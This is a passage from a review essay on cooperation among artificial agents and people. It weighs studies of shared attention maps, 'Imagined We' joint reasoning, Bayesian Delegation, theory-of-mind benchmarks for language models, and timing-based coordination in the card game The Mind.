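so they would score about 0.99, well above MATE's 0.823. The rule ignores colours and positions, so relabelling does not disturb it. Strangers would not even need to use the same odds, as long as they did not both always switch or both always stay. A trained agent might not find this rule, but the calculation shows that visible pointing is enough to solve the game. Benintendi and colleagues did not test visible pointing or any other rival channel.

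In *Spatial Intention Maps for Multi-Agent Mobile Manipulation* (2021), robots share a map that shows the action each has most recently chosen. Like an attention map, it marks places in the scene, but it shows what a partner has decided to do rather than what is influencing its decision.

A channel of arbitrary symbols is less promising. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) explains that two agents can swap the meanings of their symbols without losing any points, so separately trained pairs end up with incompatible codes. But training can reduce this problem too. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), agents trained with a scrambled channel learned to work out a code with each new partner during the episode, which helped them communicate with strangers. Reference to objects probably makes a channel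 easier to use, but it may not be essential.

The experiments also don't show that the agents need to be aware of sharing attention. Benintendi and colleagues write that joint attention requires mutual awareness and present MATE as meeting that requirement. Each agent receives the other's map, and its memory might keep track of whether the other is following its lead. But nothing in the design explicitly represents that the partner can see the agent's own map, and the researchers did not look for such a representation in the trained networks. On Siposova and Carpenter's scale, the experiments show at most that each agent monitors the other's attention.

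The card game can be solved with attention maps shared in only one direction. If only B received a map, A could choose a card and B could copy the choice. The ablation removed the maps in both directions at once. Removing them in only one direction would show whether two-way attention adds anything, a comparison that the experiments with shared gaze cursors also lacked.

MATE's new partners are also less unfamiliar than a human would be. They come from separate runs of the same program, with the same network and the same loss, and each transmits a map from inside its network. Fernando and colleagues objected that the 2021 bonus needs access to another agent's internal states. The same objection applies to MATE, which needs that access during play as well as training. A person could perhaps supply a map through an eye tracker, but people's eyes wander, and the study included no human partners.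 The need for an object detector is a smaller obstacle, because the agents use it only in training.

### Inferring a partner's intention instead

Other recent methods infer a new partner's intentions from its actions, so they need no extra channel. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that prepares several specialist agents and switches between them during a game.

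The method first trains a varied pool of pairs, then groups pairs that still play well after exchanging partners. The similarity of pairs A and B is their total score after the exchange divided by their total score with their original partners. If each pair scores 200 with its original partners and 150 after the exchange, the similarity is 300/400, or 0.75. The method then trains one specialist to play with each group.

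It also trains networks to predict a partner's next useful action, such as picking up an onion. Each group has its own network, and a general network learns from all the groups. During a game, the system compares each group network's predictions with the general network's and uses the specialist for the group whose predictions have been closest so far.

With ten new partners in the original Overcooked, this system matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole pool in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the agents had limited views. Removing the selection step lowered the average score, so identifying the partner's strategy helped. However, predicting basic moves such as "left" worked almost as well as predicting intentions. The partners were all artificial, and Gessler and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar situations is another reason for caution about results from these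 kitchens.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* also tested its system, PIP, with people. PIP estimates where an unseen partner is and what it will do, both in the next few steps and over the longer term. It learns to make these estimates from the partner's true positions and actions, which a simulator can supply but which would be hard to collect in the real world. During play, it uses only its own observations.

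In an open kitchen with 12 unfamiliar partners, PIP scored 249.0 ± 12.2, compared with 165.5 ± 10.6 for the best rival. In a kitchen that forced the agents to work in separate areas, its lead was well within the error (25.4 ± 8.9 compared with 24.0 ± 4.3). PIP also trains with a better range of simulated partners, and both this and the estimates improved its score in the open kitchen. A version with neither scored 163.3, the better range of partners alone raised this to 181.6, and the estimates alone raised it to 183.1. When the researchers blocked the estimates during play, the score fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of sight, as expected if the estimates were supplying the missing information.

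Sixty-six people then played a two-minute game with each of three agents, PIP and two others, without knowing which was which. They averaged 476.0 points with PIP, compared with 370.4 and 355.7 with the others. Forty-eight of them ranked PIP first. They benefited from a partner that modelled them, even though PIP does not represent anything as shared and sends no signal about its own attention.

No experiment has compared MATE with either method, and they suit somewhat different problems. Inferring an intention works when a partner already has one and its behaviour reveals it. In the card game, neither agent has a reason to prefer a particular card, and neither can see any behaviour to interpret, so they have to reach a choice together. Foraging would suit a comparison better because an agent can watch its partner walk towards an apple. Comparing MATE with a method that predicts the partner's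 destination would show whether seeing a partner's attention adds anything to seeing where it goes.

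## Agents that reason from a joint point of view

An agent has difficulty inferring its partner's intention when the partner is also trying to infer the agent's. In the stag hunt, Anna's choice depends on Ben's and his on hers, so neither has a settled intention for the other to infer. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a solution called we-reasoning, in which both hunters ask what they should do as a single agent. That agent would choose the stag, which gives each hunter 4, over hares, which give each hunter 3. Each hunter then does their part. Anna no longer has to estimate how likely Ben is to hunt the stag, although she still loses if Ben doesn't reason as she does.

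Tao Gao, Stephanie Stacy, Ning Tang, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have built artificial agents that reason from a joint point of view, an approach they call the "Imagined We". *Intuitive Signaling Through an "Imagined We"* (Stacy, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) outlined a version for communication.

### One joint mind, imagined separately

A central controller that knew everything the agents knew and directed all their actions could coordinate them perfectly. No such controller exists, so each agent models one as a mind with beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent works out what that mind would have each member of the team do, then does its own part and expects the others to do theirs.

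The joint mind contains only public information, so it excludes what one agent alone knows until a signal or an action makes it public. The public belief in Hanabi is restricted in the same way, but it is only about hidden cards, while the joint mind also includes goals. The Hanabi players could all compute the same belief, whereas each agent here may imagine a somewhat different "we".

The design draws on Tomasello's theory of shared intentionality and on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argues that people with a joint commitment pursue a goal "as a body", so that none of them may withdraw alone. It is also close to the design that Campbell's account suggests, except that its "we" exists only as separate copies in the agents, whereas Campbell's joint relation holds between two people.

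### Choosing and reading a signal

*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the approach to explain how a vague word can be enough to identify a target. In its game, a speaker and a listener stand on a grid of coloured shapes, and only the speaker knows which one is the target. She can walk to an item, quit, or name one colour or shape without losing points. If she names a feature, the listener takes a turn. Both players earn 8 points if either reaches the target, and both lose 1 point for every step either takes, even if they walk to the wrong item.

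The speaker chooses a signal s for the true target g with probability

P(s | g) ∝ exp(β E[U(s, g)]),

where E[U(s, g)] is the payoff she expects from the signal and β sets how reliably she picks the best one. She works out that payoff by averaging over the actions a that might follow:

E[U(s, g)] = Σₐ P(a | s) U(a, g).

U(a, g) is the payoff of action a when g is the target. To predict the action, she considers how the signal would change the joint mind:

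P(a | s) = Σ_w P(w | s) P(a | w).

Here w is a goal that the joint mind might have, and P(a | w) is the probability that a sensible team with that goal would take action a. Finally, the signal changes the probability of each joint goal by Bayes' rule:

P(w | s) ∝ P(s | w) P(w),

where P(w) is the probability before the signal, and P(s | w) depends on whether the signal is true of w. The speaker's private knowledge enters only through U(a, g). She predicts the effect of her words from the public point of view, then judges that effect by what she alone knows.

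Suppose two items are green, and naming a shape would not tell them apart. One is 2 steps from the speaker and 6 from the listener, and the other is 6 steps from the speaker and 2 from the listener.

| Target | Payoff if the speaker fetches it | Payoff if the listener fetches it |
|---|---|---|
| **Green item near the speaker** | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| **Green item near the listener** | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |

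The speaker says "green", which describes both items, so the word's literal meaning leaves them equally likely. But if the target were near the speaker, under the joint plan she would have gone to get it instead of speaking. So "green" must mean the item near the listener.

The speaker can foresee this, so when the target is near the listener, she expects 6 points from speaking and 2 from walking. The simulations set β = 4, which makes her e¹⁶ (nearly nine million) times as likely to speak as to walk. A listener who considered only what "green" means would have to guess. Speaking would then be worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−6) = 0 points, so the speaker would do better to walk the 6 steps herself.

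### How well the joint model communicates

Stacy and colleagues compared these agents with two simpler kinds. The first was based on Rational Speech Acts (RSA), a standard model of language in which a listener considers what a speaker would have said about each possible item, and the speaker anticipates this reasoning. They let the RSA speaker walk or quit and account for the effort of walking, but the listener ignored that effort when interpreting signals. The second kind, Joint Utility, used the effort of walking to decide who was responsible for which item, but its speakers chose at random among true signals.

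With nine items on the grid, each colour or shape applies to three items on average. The Imagined We agents still earned 71.5 percent of the best possible payoff, compared with 3.7 percent for the RSA agents and 19.4 percent for the Joint Utility agents. RSA speakers expected listeners to misunderstand them and no longer used signals successfully. Joint Utility speakers kept signalling but sent their listeners to the wrong items.

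Stacy and colleagues then varied how many layers of reasoning the agents used, with six items on the grid and a barrier near one of the players. The shallowest Imagined We pair earned 77.7 percent of the best payoff with the barrier near the listener and 64.0 percent with it near the speaker, compared with 50.0 and 44.5 percent for the deepest RSA pair. Extra layers helped both kinds of agent, but a deep speaker did worst of all with a shallow listener because she expected him to work out more than he could. Agents that shared a joint point of view also made this mistake.

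These percentages come only from trials in which the best plan was for the listener to fetch the target. All three kinds of speaker fetch it themselves when that is the best plan, so including those trials would have narrowed the gaps without reversing them. The simulations included no people.

A more serious problem is that the RSA listener doesn't take into account that the speaker chose to speak instead of walking. Suppose he did, while believing that she expects him to guess. If the target is near her, she gives up 6 points by speaking. If it is near him, she gives up only 2. Speaking looks like a mistake either way, but a much smaller one if the target is near him, so with β = 4 he should favour the item near him by nearly nine million to one. This listener reaches the right answer without a joint mind, by modelling the speaker as an individual who shares his payoff. Stacy and colleagues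 show that a listener should combine the meaning of a word with the effort of acting on it, but their comparison doesn't include a listener like this one, so their results don't show that he should do so from a joint point of view.

### Hunting together without a word

When several goals are equally good, a team also has to settle on one. In *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* (2020), Tang, Stacy and colleagues introduced a model of this in which two agents committed to one of several goals even when their observations were noisy. That study did not compare agents with people, but *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) did, using a video game in which three hunters chase one, two or four stags. The stags are faster, so the hunters have to work together. The team earns a point whenever a hunter touches a stag.

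An Imagined We hunter repeats three steps.

1. It draws a stag at random, according to how likely it thinks each one is to be the joint goal.
2. It works out how a single mind would move all three hunters to catch that stag, and makes its own move in the plan.
3. It watches what all three hunters do and updates the probabilities with P(w | a) ∝ P(a | w) P(w), where a is now the movement of the whole team.

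Suppose there are two stags, and a hunter at first thinks each is equally likely to be the team's goal. If the team's movement is three times as likely under a plan to chase the left stag as under a plan to chase the right one, the probability that the left stag is the goal rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A second such movement raises it to 0.9. No one has to choose the goal beforehand. Chance first favors one stag, and the hunters' visible movements then reinforce that choice, much as coin tosses and visible pointing would settle the game with five interchangeable cards.

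For step 2, Tang and colleagues gave the hunters a policy trained with MADDPG to chase a single stag. For comparison, they used MADDPG to train reward-sharing hunters separately for each number of stags. The reward-sharing hunters had no representation of a joint goal. The two kinds of hunter were identical when there was only one stag.

As the number of stags grew, the reward-sharing hunters scored less, even though there was more to catch. The Imagined We hunters' score did not change significantly. Thirty-three students, playing in 11 groups of three without explicit communication, scored more with four stags than with one or two. The students also stayed in contact with a stag for three or more time steps more often than the Imagined We hunters, who did so more often than the reward-sharing hunters. Long contact suggests that the hunters had cornered the stag, although nobody had told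 the players that it mattered.

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to joint commitment, but one of their measures fits that explanation poorly. They calculated how widely each team's touches were spread over the stags. With two stags, the Imagined We teams' touches were the most concentrated on one stag, and the reward-sharing teams' touches were the least. With four, the reward-sharing teams' touches were the most concentrated. The measure leaves out failed chases, so hunters that pursue different stags and seldom reach them can look more focused than they are.

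When there were four stags, people did better than the Imagined We hunters, possibly because people were less rigid. Tang and colleagues suggest that once two players had a stag under control, the third was free to go after another. The model always treats the three hunters as one team with one target.

This assumption also gives the model an advantage in the comparison. Its designers supplied a list of possible goals, a policy for chasing one stag, and the rule that the team has one goal at a time, while the reward-sharing hunters had to learn all this by trial and error. Building in the rule can be defended as a fair way to test the theory, since the theory is that people bring this rule to cooperation. But a hunter that guessed each partner's target separately, joined the majority and used the same one-stag policy would have had most of the same advantages without imagining a "we".

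Zhao's (2023) master's thesis, *Imagined We*, describes another failure of reward sharing. When the team divided rewards equally and each hunter faced a movement penalty of 0.01, the hunters learned to stand still. Each did better by leaving the work to the others, so none of them caught anything. Hunters kept hunting when most of the reward went to whoever was nearest the kill. Zhao argues that real cooperation has to overcome such conflicts of interest, but the thesis tests Imagined We hunters only without movement penalties, so it doesn't show that they would.

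### When the imagined minds differ

Three hunters may not imagine the same joint goal. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting Through an “Imagined We”* (2025) tested the hunters in live games with people, and its recordings show such disagreements. In one, a simulated hunter first chases a different target from its two simulated partners, then joins them. In another, a simulated hunter chases one person's target but happens to switch just as the second person joins in. All three eventually settle on the same target.

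The hunters can resolve disagreements of this kind because they can see one another and lose only time to a false start. The canteen players could not see each other choose, so they had no chance to adjust. An imagined joint mind would be much less reliable in their situation, unless the agents had some other way to check that they were imagining the same thing.

The live games also provide the best human evidence for the model so far. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting* reports that mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed much like all-human teams, and that people experienced the teamwork similarly. When reward-sharing hunters replaced people instead, teams performed worse and people had a worse experience of the teamwork. Other people who watched the games rated every member of the human and Imagined We teams as contributing a lot to the catch, however far that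 member was from the prey.

In 2022, Tang and colleagues could only put a simulated hunter into recordings of human games, where neither the other players nor the stags could react to it. The live games remove that weakness, but they compare the Imagined We only with reward sharing. People might work equally well with any partner that notices what they are chasing and comes to help.

### Joint minds or models of individuals?

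In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed Bayesian Delegation, a method that at first seems not to involve a joint mind. They present it as theory of mind, in which each agent infers the others' intentions from their actions. The agents carry out sub-tasks, such as chopping a tomato, in kitchens modelled on Overcooked. They cannot communicate and do not train together.

Each agent considers every way of assigning the cooks to the available sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four, including two in which both cooks work on the same thing. The agent then calculates

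P(z | H) ∝ P(z) Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, z),

where z is an assignment, H is everything that has happened so far, aₜ is what all the cooks did at time t, and sₜ is the state of the kitchen at that time. The prior P(z) favours sub-tasks that the cooks can finish quickly. An assignment gains probability when each cook's movements would help to complete the sub-task it gives that cook. The agent acts on the most likely assignment and recalculates at every step.

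Bayesian Delegation combines individual modelling with joint reasoning, and already contains much of the Imagined We. If the assignment gives two cooks different sub-tasks, each predicts the other's movements and plans around them. But if both have the same sub-task, each imagines a central planner that controls them both, then carries out its own share of the plan. The beliefs about assignments also depend only on what everyone has seen, so an agent infers its own role as an outside observer would and ignores its private intentions.

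Wang and colleagues compared it with versions that lacked one of its parts, and with a greedy agent that ignored other agents' plans. The table gives the average number of time steps (with standard errors) that teams of identical agents needed for a recipe. Games lasted at most 100 steps.

| | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian Delegation** | 35.3 ± 1.4 | 34.5 ± 1.7 |
| **Without learning from others' actions** | 37.6 ± 1.6 | 41.3 ± 2.3 |
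| **Without the preference for quick sub-tasks** | 50.4 ± 2.0 | 56.8 ± 2.1 |
| **Without shared sub-tasks** | 71.6 ± 2.4 | 67.2 ± 2.3 |
| **Greedy** | 71.1 ± 2.4 | 75.9 ± 2.3 |

Removing shared sub-tasks hurt performance the most. In kitchens divided by a counter, where the cooks had to pass food across, agents that could not plan a sub-task together failed. Learning from the others' actions, the part most like theory of mind, made little difference with two cooks but saved nearly seven steps with three. When Wang and colleagues mixed different types of agent, the full method averaged 48.3 steps and the version without the preference for quick sub-tasks averaged 48.8, a difference too small to show which is better.

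Planning jointly also had a drawback. If a cook has to pass both lettuce and a tomato across the counter for its partner to chop, it should fetch the tomato as soon as it has put down the lettuce. These agents could not tell that their part of the lettuce sub-task was over, because the joint plan covers the sub-task until both cooks have finished it.

The results favour agents that can represent a task as shared, but they don't show that agents need an imagined planner to carry it out. None of the comparison agents planned a shared sub-task by predicting what its partner would do as an individual. The agents in *Interactive inference* (2022) come closer to doing this. In its simulations, two agents have to agree on whether to press a red or a blue button. Each keeps its own beliefs about the joint goal, updates them by watching the other move, and moves in a way that makes its intention clear.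 If only one agent knows the right button, it will even choose a less efficient movement to help the other work it out. The agents represent a joint goal but do not imagine a single mind controlling them both.

Forber (2025) argues that cooperative behaviour varies enormously and that some of it requires no complex cognition. If so, a successful hunt is not enough to show that the hunters imagine a "we". The chimpanzees in the easy stag hunts, for example, may simply have followed a leader.

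Evidence from human memory also fits both readings. In the experiments in *What's Yours Is Mine* (2026), people were better at recognising items connected with a partner's goal. The paper uses shared intentionality as its framework, but a person could remember such an item because it matters to "us" or because it matters to the partner.

Defenders of joint models can argue that they need less computation than individual models, even when both give the same answer. Two agents that model each other must decide how many layers of reasoning to consider, and Stacy and colleagues found that one layer of joint reasoning could beat several layers of RSA reasoning. But joint planning also becomes hard to compute, because the numbers of possible assignments and joint actions grow exponentially with the size of the team. Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need norms, conventions and hierarchies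 instead.

The dispute is hard to settle in games where all the agents receive the same reward, because joint and individual reasoning then usually lead to the same actions. In Anna and Ben's stag hunt, they can lead to different ones. If Anna reasons individually and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Ben will hunt the stag, she will take the hare, for 3 points instead of an expected 2.4. With we-reasoning, she would do her part in catching the stag. Whether that is wise depends on whether Ben also uses we-reasoning, which Anna has to judge as an individual before she can safely use it herself.

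### Common ground as a shortcut

Imagined We hunters keep revising their model of the joint mind throughout the game. People who have settled into a way of working together seem to do much less of this. Drivers, for example, do not normally model each other's beliefs about which side of the road to use. In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (2024), van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn follow Clark in arguing that people usually rely on common ground and actively model each other only when something goes wrong.

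They simulated this with a cooperative card game called The Game. Two players try to get rid of 98 cards, numbered from 2 to 99, by placing them on four piles that run either up from 1 or down from 100. Each player holds seven cards, must play at least two per turn and cannot talk about them. A player who puts 60 on an ascending pile that stood at 57 may ruin a partner's plan to play 59 there. The score is the number of cards played before someone gets stuck.

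Each simulated agent has an "eagerness" that affects how readily it plays more than two cards. It adjusts its eagerness after watching its partner, and also adjusts how much weight it gives its own advantage. It assumes common ground once its partner's behaviour has stopped changing and its own adjustments have stopped affecting the score. It then stops adjusting and stops modelling its partner.

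Over 100 rounds of 50 games, the agents learned to play about 87 to 90 cards per game. Collaborative play yielded about 2.6 more cards per game than egocentric play, a small but highly significant difference. Scores held steady after both agents had assumed common ground. Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that common ground increases joint performance and reduces the need to model a partner.

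The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. The agents improved while they were still adapting to each other, and assuming common ground only preserved that improvement. Even that is unsurprising, because two agents whose behaviour has already stopped changing should play about as well when a program prevents further changes. The simulation shows that the shortcut can be safe, but not that agents gain anything from representing their habits as shared. Each agent applies its own stopping rule, and neither checks whether the other has stopped.

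If one agent assumes common ground while its partner is still changing, the pair slowly drifts towards playing individually. The decline is rapid if both assume it wrongly. An agent that has stopped modelling its partner also cannot notice that a better strategy exists. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest letting the agents discuss their strategy, so that either could propose a change. They also accept that checking whether common ground exists takes theory of mind, so assuming it saves effort only after someone has checked.

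## Predicting behaviour by representing what is shared

An Imagined We hunter uses its joint model to choose its own moves. An observer could use a similar model to predict other people. For example, a robot might use one to predict what two people clearing a table will do before it offers to help. The model could record what each person believes and, separately, what the two share. To test whether the separate record improves prediction, researchers have to remove it and leave everything else in place, which they have seldom done.

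### Tracking five minds in a video

Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*, built a program that uses video of two people interacting without speaking to track their beliefs about the objects around them. It keeps five "minds", which are lists of objects and their properties, such as location.

In one video, a man puts a teddy bear on a desk and leaves the room, and his companion hides it in a bag. When he comes back and spreads his hands in confusion, the companion does the same, pretending not to know. Suppose the two had looked at the bear on the desk together before he left. On his return, the five minds should contain these entries:

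| Mind | Where the bear is |
|---|---|
| **The man's own** | On the desk |
| **The companion's own** | In the bag |
| **The man's model of the companion** | On the desk |
| **The companion's model of the man** | On the desk |
| **The common mind** | On the desk |

The common mind is out of date because nobody has openly shared the bear's new location. Fan and colleagues use the common mind instead of endless layers of beliefs about beliefs, citing evidence that people rarely reason beyond one or two layers.

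The program updates the five minds in three steps.

1. It detects the people and objects, estimates each person's pose and gaze, and links each person to whatever they are attending to.
2. It divides the video into stretches of similar movement and joins these into events of three kinds: no communication, attention following (one person observes the other) and joint attention.
3. For each object and each mind, it predicts whether the object enters the mind, its entry changes, the person loses track of it, or nothing happens.

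A glance or a gesture helps the program recognise the event and shows which object the event concerns. Fan and colleagues trained the program on human annotations of 62 videos and tested it on another 26. In the annotations, the common mind changed only during joint attention.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a program misses real changes or reports false ones. They averaged it over the four possible outcomes, and a perfect program would score 1. The table also averages the two people's results.

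| | Own minds | Models of the other | Common mind | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full program** | 0.437 | 0.350 | 0.299 | 0.375 |
| **Without joining stretches into events** | 0.356 | 0.308 | 0.274 | 0.320 |
| **With events guessed from their usual frequency** | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.273 | 0.326 |
| **With random event labels** | 0.365 | 0.316 | 0.278 | 0.328 |

All three reduced versions lack part of the event recognition but keep the common mind. The results therefore show that recognising events helps a program track beliefs, but not that a common mind helps. Testing that would require comparing how well the program predicts each person's own beliefs, or next action, with and without the common mind.

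The common mind was also the hardest to predict. Nothing changes in the vast majority of frames, so a program that always answered "no change" would score about 0.25, not far below 0.299. Event recognition improved the score for the common mind much less than the scores for people's own minds, even though only joint attention could change the common mind. The program may have had too few examples to learn from, since the annotations contain just 204 changes to the common mind among more than 142,000 labels.

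Fan and colleagues also used the program to summarise videos by picking out moments when beliefs changed. Thirty-three viewers preferred its summaries to those of three existing methods. Again, the program used all five minds, so the common mind's contribution is unknown.

### Inferring who is cooperating with whom

An observer may also need to know which people are working together. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied this in *Theory of Minds* (2019) with a stag hunt on a grid, where three hunters move among two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, which the hunters split, but at least two of them have to enter its square at the same moment to catch it.

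Their model explains the hunters' movements with two kinds of planning. In individual planning, a hunter predicts what the others will do and picks the moves that earn it the most. In joint planning, the hunters work out a single plan for the team, as Imagined We hunters do. The model can combine the two, for example with A planning alone against a team of B and C. It then weighs each possible arrangement by how well that arrangement explains the moves so far, as Bayesian Delegation does with assignments of cooks to sub-tasks.

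Thirty-seven people watched nine such hunts and rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. Both people and the model could often infer who was cooperating from a single move. In one hunt, B and C seemed to be cornering a stag until C went after a hare instead, and both the ratings and the model's estimates reversed. People sometimes recognised cooperation sooner than the model did, perhaps because they expected it from the start.

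The participants also predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at above 0.7. A version without joint planning, in which hunters reasoned about one another only as individuals, matched the participants' predictions less well. This comparison isolates the effect of a shared plan, rather than shared attention or knowledge.

The study by Shum and colleagues has two weaknesses. First, its joint planners maximise the team's total reward, while its individual planners maximise only their own. The study did not include a hunter that plans individually but values its partners' points, which might move in much the same way as a joint planner. Second, the test measures how well the model matches people's expectations about hunters in designed scenes. This is good evidence that people think of others as teams, but weaker evidence that doing so makes their predictions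 more accurate.

### Questions about interacting minds

Benchmarks for language models test prediction less directly, with questions about what people in a scene believe or want. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has 900 questions about simulated households, shown partly in video and partly in text. In one scene, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in a cabinet, and he finds nothing there. The model must say whether Jessica, if she knows what is in the cabinet, is helping him, hindering him or indifferent. Other questions are about what someone believes about an object or another person's goal.

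People answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly, while the best general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered 56.4 percent correctly. The researchers' own system reached 76.6 percent by using a language model to estimate how likely each action and remark would be if each possible answer were true. Without that step, its accuracy fell to 55.3 percent.

Scores have since risen. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.5 percent for GPT-5.4 alone and 94.6 percent with the paper's method, slightly above the human score. The method keeps a separate store of evidence for each person, containing only what that person saw, heard, said or did, and then checks which evidence bears on the question.

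With an older model, GPT-4o, the full method scored 92.6 percent, compared with 89.5 percent when it used evidence from the whole scene regardless of who had access to it, and 80.3 percent without the relevance check. Separate stores helped by keeping each person's knowledge apart, and no version of the method represents anything as shared.

In *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024) tested common ground itself, using recorded telephone conversations. In one, A asks, "And now are you not smoking?" and B answers, "No. I am smoking." Annotators had marked whether each speaker believed a statement such as "B is now not smoking" and whether each took it to be in the common ground. The researchers turned these marks into 7,374 yes-or-no questions, some as deep as what A believes that B believes that A believes.

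| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Random guessing** | 50.4% |
| **GPT-4** | 63.4% |
| **Mistral-7B, trained on the task** | 64.0% |
| **System with explicit beliefs and common ground** | 71.0% |
| **People** | 80.0% |

GPT-4 and Mistral-7B are from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The human score comes from two graduate students who answered only sixty questions.

There are two reasons to doubt that the explicit system's lead is evidence for representing common ground. First, the system turned its predictions into answers using the same rules that Soubki and colleagues had used to write the answer key, which the language models did not have. Second, it derived the common ground by a fixed rule from its predictions of the two speakers' beliefs, so the common ground added no information to those predictions, although it may have been a convenient way of organising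 them.

A model that infers people's mental states well may still be poor at predicting their behaviour. *DialToM* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 93.5 percent of retrospective questions about one set of dialogues but scored 14.7 percent at forecasting how the dialogues would develop. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell much less, from 97.7 to 83.1 percent.

### Knowing what a partner knows and acting on it

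To cooperate, an agent has to act on its prediction as well as make it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two abilities in 300 simulated household tasks, most of them for three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had everyone's private information, so that failures would not simply reflect trouble moving around or handling objects.

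Seven language models attempted each task three times. After each attempt, they answered questions about what their partners knew. On the harder half of the benchmark, they succeeded in 3.3 to 8.3 percent of attempts, and no model completed any task all three times. They averaged 45 percent on the questions about their partners' knowledge.

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can state what others know but cannot reliably use it, but results from the easier half of the benchmark complicate this. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5 percent of attempts there but answered only 27.5 percent of the belief questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro also scored higher on completion than on belief questions. All seven models did better on the belief questions in the harder half than in the easier one. The program that generated the tasks worked mostly from examples that models had failed, especially for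 the harder half. The gap between answering and acting therefore depends partly on how the researchers produced the tasks.

The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven cases, an agent told its partner something important only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its physical job, such as opening a fridge, but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. These eight are failures of grounding, which also occur in dialogue between language models. None of the agents had an explicit record of what the team had established together, so the study identifies a need for one but does not test whether it would help.

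### When everyone shares the same mistake

Better predictions can also fail to help because acting on the ones that are still wrong does harm. If acting on a correct belief gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses 2, an agent has to be right more than two thirds of the time for acting on its beliefs to be better than ignoring them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured such thresholds in several games and found that accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether a team would benefit.

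In one game, a coordinator had to assign workers to tasks by guessing their hidden preferences. If its errors were random, it had to guess right 66 to 78 percent of the time to beat doing nothing, depending on the penalty for a bad assignment. Trained classifiers were right only 42 to 53 percent of the time, but most of their mistakes were harmless, and using them beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 comparisons.

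A second experiment examined shared beliefs directly, using four Hanabi players who each had one of two hidden conventions for reading hints. For some players, a colour hint meant "play this card" and a number hint meant "keep these"; for the others, the meanings were reversed. To give a useful hint, a player had to know which convention the receiver used. The researchers planted errors in players' beliefs about their teammates' conventions, either independently for each player or identically for everyone observing the same teammate. Accuracy was the same in both conditions.

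Teams did worse when their errors were identical. On a scale from 0 (a team that ignored the conventions) to 1 (a team that knew them all), identical errors lowered the score by 0.17 to 0.35 whenever the team could survive at least one serious mistake. Suppose two players each misread a teammate one time in five, and an important card is lost only if both do. With independent errors, the team loses the card 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. With identical errors, it loses the card 20 percent of the time, because neither player can make up for the other's mistake.

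Copies of a language model have a similar problem, because they tend to make the same errors. When they read the opening of a game and judged teammates who had received a hint, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11 percent of the time. The chance that three copies all misread the same teammate fell proportionally much less, from 16 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 9 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4 to 0.15 percent.

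This experiment isolates the effect of holding the same belief, which was harmful, but it leaves out the main reason for wanting a shared belief. In the Bayesian Action Decoder, players need the same public belief to interpret each other's moves. Here, a hint works if it fits the receiver's convention, whether or not the other players agree on what that convention is. The players' beliefs are also only aligned, because players didn't have to represent their teammates as holding the same belief. A player that knew they had all relied on the same evidence could avoid treating their agreement as confirmation.

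### Coordinating through timing alone

In the card game The Mind, two players hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and must play them all in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. Each has to predict the other using only their own cards, the cards already played and how long the other has waited. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) had 150 people play the game with computer partners that followed known rules. They also tested ten language models and three agents that operated the game through its screen.

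Some partners followed a rule of waiting half a second for every number between the last card played and their own lowest card, so after a 20 they would wait ten seconds before playing a 40. Two players with exactly the same tempo would never make a mistake, so the rule is a convention that needs no theory of mind.

Other partners treated silence as evidence. The longer the other player waits, the less likely it is that they hold a low card. These partners calculated this with Bayes' rule and played once they were 85 percent confident of holding the lowest card. Some partners of both kinds also adjusted their tempo. If one expected half a second per number and saw the other player take a full second, its new estimate would be

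0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 seconds.

People and models generally did best with the partners that drew conclusions from silence. That strategy also best described the behaviour of the larger models, and of people playing with the more sophisticated partners. With simpler partners, a constant waiting time described people's behaviour better. The best language models matched or exceeded people in accuracy and speed, although the speeds are hard to compare because the models received the passing time as text, in simulated steps.

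People improved more during the game. The table shows how often players went too early in the first and last thirds of their cards, with partners that adjusted their tempo.

| | People | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner with a fixed rule for waiting** | 18.8% → 12.6% | 9.5% → 9.4% |
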